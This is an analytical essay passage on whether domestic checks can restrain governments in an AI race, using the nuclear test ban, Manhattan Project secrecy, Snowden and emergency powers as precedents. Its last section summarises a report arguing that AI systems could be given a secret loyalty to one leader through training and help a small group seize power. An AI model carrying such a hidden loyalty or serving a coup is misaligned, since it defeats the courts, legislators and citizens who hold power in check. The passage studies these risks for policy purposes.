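The campaign against nuclear testing is the best historical evidence that public pressure can restrain states in an arms race. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with more than twice the expected force. Its fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Millions of people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal from more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St. Louis collected children's milk teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day strike for peace.

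The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, all three signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives the protesters much of the credit for the test ban. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, also thought they had moved the president towards a treaty. Other historians put more weight on strategy. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the ban as part of a settlement between the superpowers over Germany, which helped to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Kennedy also hoped the ban might hinder China's efforts to build a bomb. The Cuban missile crisis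 had also badly frightened the American and Soviet governments.

Public opinion was less steady than the protests suggest. Many Americans supported new tests after the Soviet Union resumed its own. Kennedy worried that the Senate would reject the treaty, so he encouraged a publicity campaign, and support rose. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. At this stage the government was influencing the public at least as much as the public was influencing the government.

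The protesters probably made a ban on visible tests more attractive to leaders who had other reasons for wanting one. They did much less to slow the arms race. The treaty allowed underground tests, which kept most of the fallout below ground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Protest faded once strontium stopped reaching children's teeth. Public pressure on AI could have a similar result, with governments restricting harmful products while their own laboratories continue out of sight.

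### Secrecy

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and Congress paid for it knowing almost nothing about it. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, began asking about a huge plant in Washington state. The Secretary of War asked him to stop, and he did. He learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945.

Courts also have difficulty restraining secret programs. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. That June Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed another program, which collected records of most Americans' phone calls. An appeals court found that program unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it a month later, almost fourteen years after it began. The court and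 Congress responded reasonably well once the program was public, but it became public only because Snowden broke the law by revealing it.

A big AI project would be hard to hide completely, for the same reasons that foreign satellites could find it. But a data centre looks much the same whether it is running weather forecasts or training a dangerous model. A committee might know the project's budget and address without knowing that its staff had skipped the safety tests.

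### Emergency powers

Governments can also claim there is no time for the usual checks. The appeals court accepted a version of this argument in September, when it held that the need to move quickly let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterwards. This makes sense in a real emergency, but an AI race could last for years, and officials who believe a rival may be about to win could call every month of it an emergency.

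Congress has found national emergencies hard to end. When Congress refused in 2019 to give Trump all the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, he declared a national emergency and took money from the military construction budget instead. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override him. A president who wanted to seize computing power for a national AI project might try something similar, and a majority in Congress would not be enough to stop it.

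### Open and closed political systems

Domestic checks are much weaker in China than in the United States. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and the full National People's Congress has never voted down a bill. Chinese leaders do sometimes respond to the public. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against strict Covid rules, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. The virus was already spreading out of control, so it is hard to say how much the protests achieved. A secret laboratory would give people far less to protest about than a lockdown did.

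This difference limits what restraint at home can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries have a reckless AI project, and that domestic checks have a 40% chance of stopping the American one and a 10% chance of stopping the Chinese one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 96%. Doubling the American figure to 80% would lower that only to 92%. If a single project is enough to cause a disaster, strong checks in one country barely reduce the danger. They help more with harms that grow with the number of projects, since the average number going ahead falls from 1.5 to 1.1.

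American restraint may not reassure Chinese officials either. They can read Judge Lin's ruling and the Pentagon's public budget, but they also know about the Manhattan Project and the phone records. Restraint that depends on voters can also disappear at the next election. The United States agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear program in 2015 and left the agreement in 2018 under a new president, although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance.

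American officials can see even less of what restrains Beijing. The Soviet Union had similar arguments in private. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design its hydrogen bomb, unsuccessfully pleaded with his superiors in 1962 to cancel a test he considered pointless. Had he succeeded, Washington would not have known why the test never took place, and could not have relied on him to stop the next one. Domestic restraints on each side can make a treaty easier to keep, but neither government can substitute the other's restraints for verification.

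### If rulers need fewer people

All of these checks ultimately depend on the people who carry out orders. If soldiers and officials refuse an illegal command, a ruler can't do much alone. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, that AI could remove this check. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

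1. Seizing or keeping power illegally has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police officers and civil servants.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work, including the fighting.
3. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader, openly or through a secret loyalty hidden in training.
4. A few people might also have sole access to the best systems, and so to better planning, hacking and weapons design than anyone trying to stop them.
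5. A small group could then take power without persuading anybody else to help.

The argument applies to an elected president as well as to a general or a company's chief executive. It also matters for the AI race, because a leader who no longer needs cooperation can ignore a court that orders a project to stop.

A government's need for people to carry out its orders is an unreliable check on its power. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other commanders cleared Tiananmen Square. Rulers have often found enough willing people, so AI would weaken a check that already fails much of the time. Still, leaders who have to worry about refusals may avoid giving some orders.

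Replacing soldiers with AI would take time, because armies would need many capable robots as well as clever software, and officers would have to hand over their own jobs. That delay would give legislators a chance to step in. But each handover could look like an ordinary way to save money or lives, so there might never be an obvious moment to object.

AI could also strengthen the checks. A congressional committee with good models could read every invoice in a defence budget, and a court could work through a case in days. This depends on the committee and the court having models about as good as the president's. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced capabilities among several institutions for that reason, along with independent audits to look for secret loyalties.

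Their most direct remedy is to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. A model that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better check than a soldier, because a ruler could not bribe it or threaten its family. But somebody has to decide what the model will refuse. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" would allow a model to refuse unlawful ones, but the Pentagon's own lawyers would normally decide what was lawful. The Pentagon also persuaded an appeals court that a supplier's power to train limits into a model can be a security risk. A government that takes that view is unlikely to let an outside company teach its AI when to disobey, so Congress would probably have to set the rule and have someone outside the executive test whether the models follow it.
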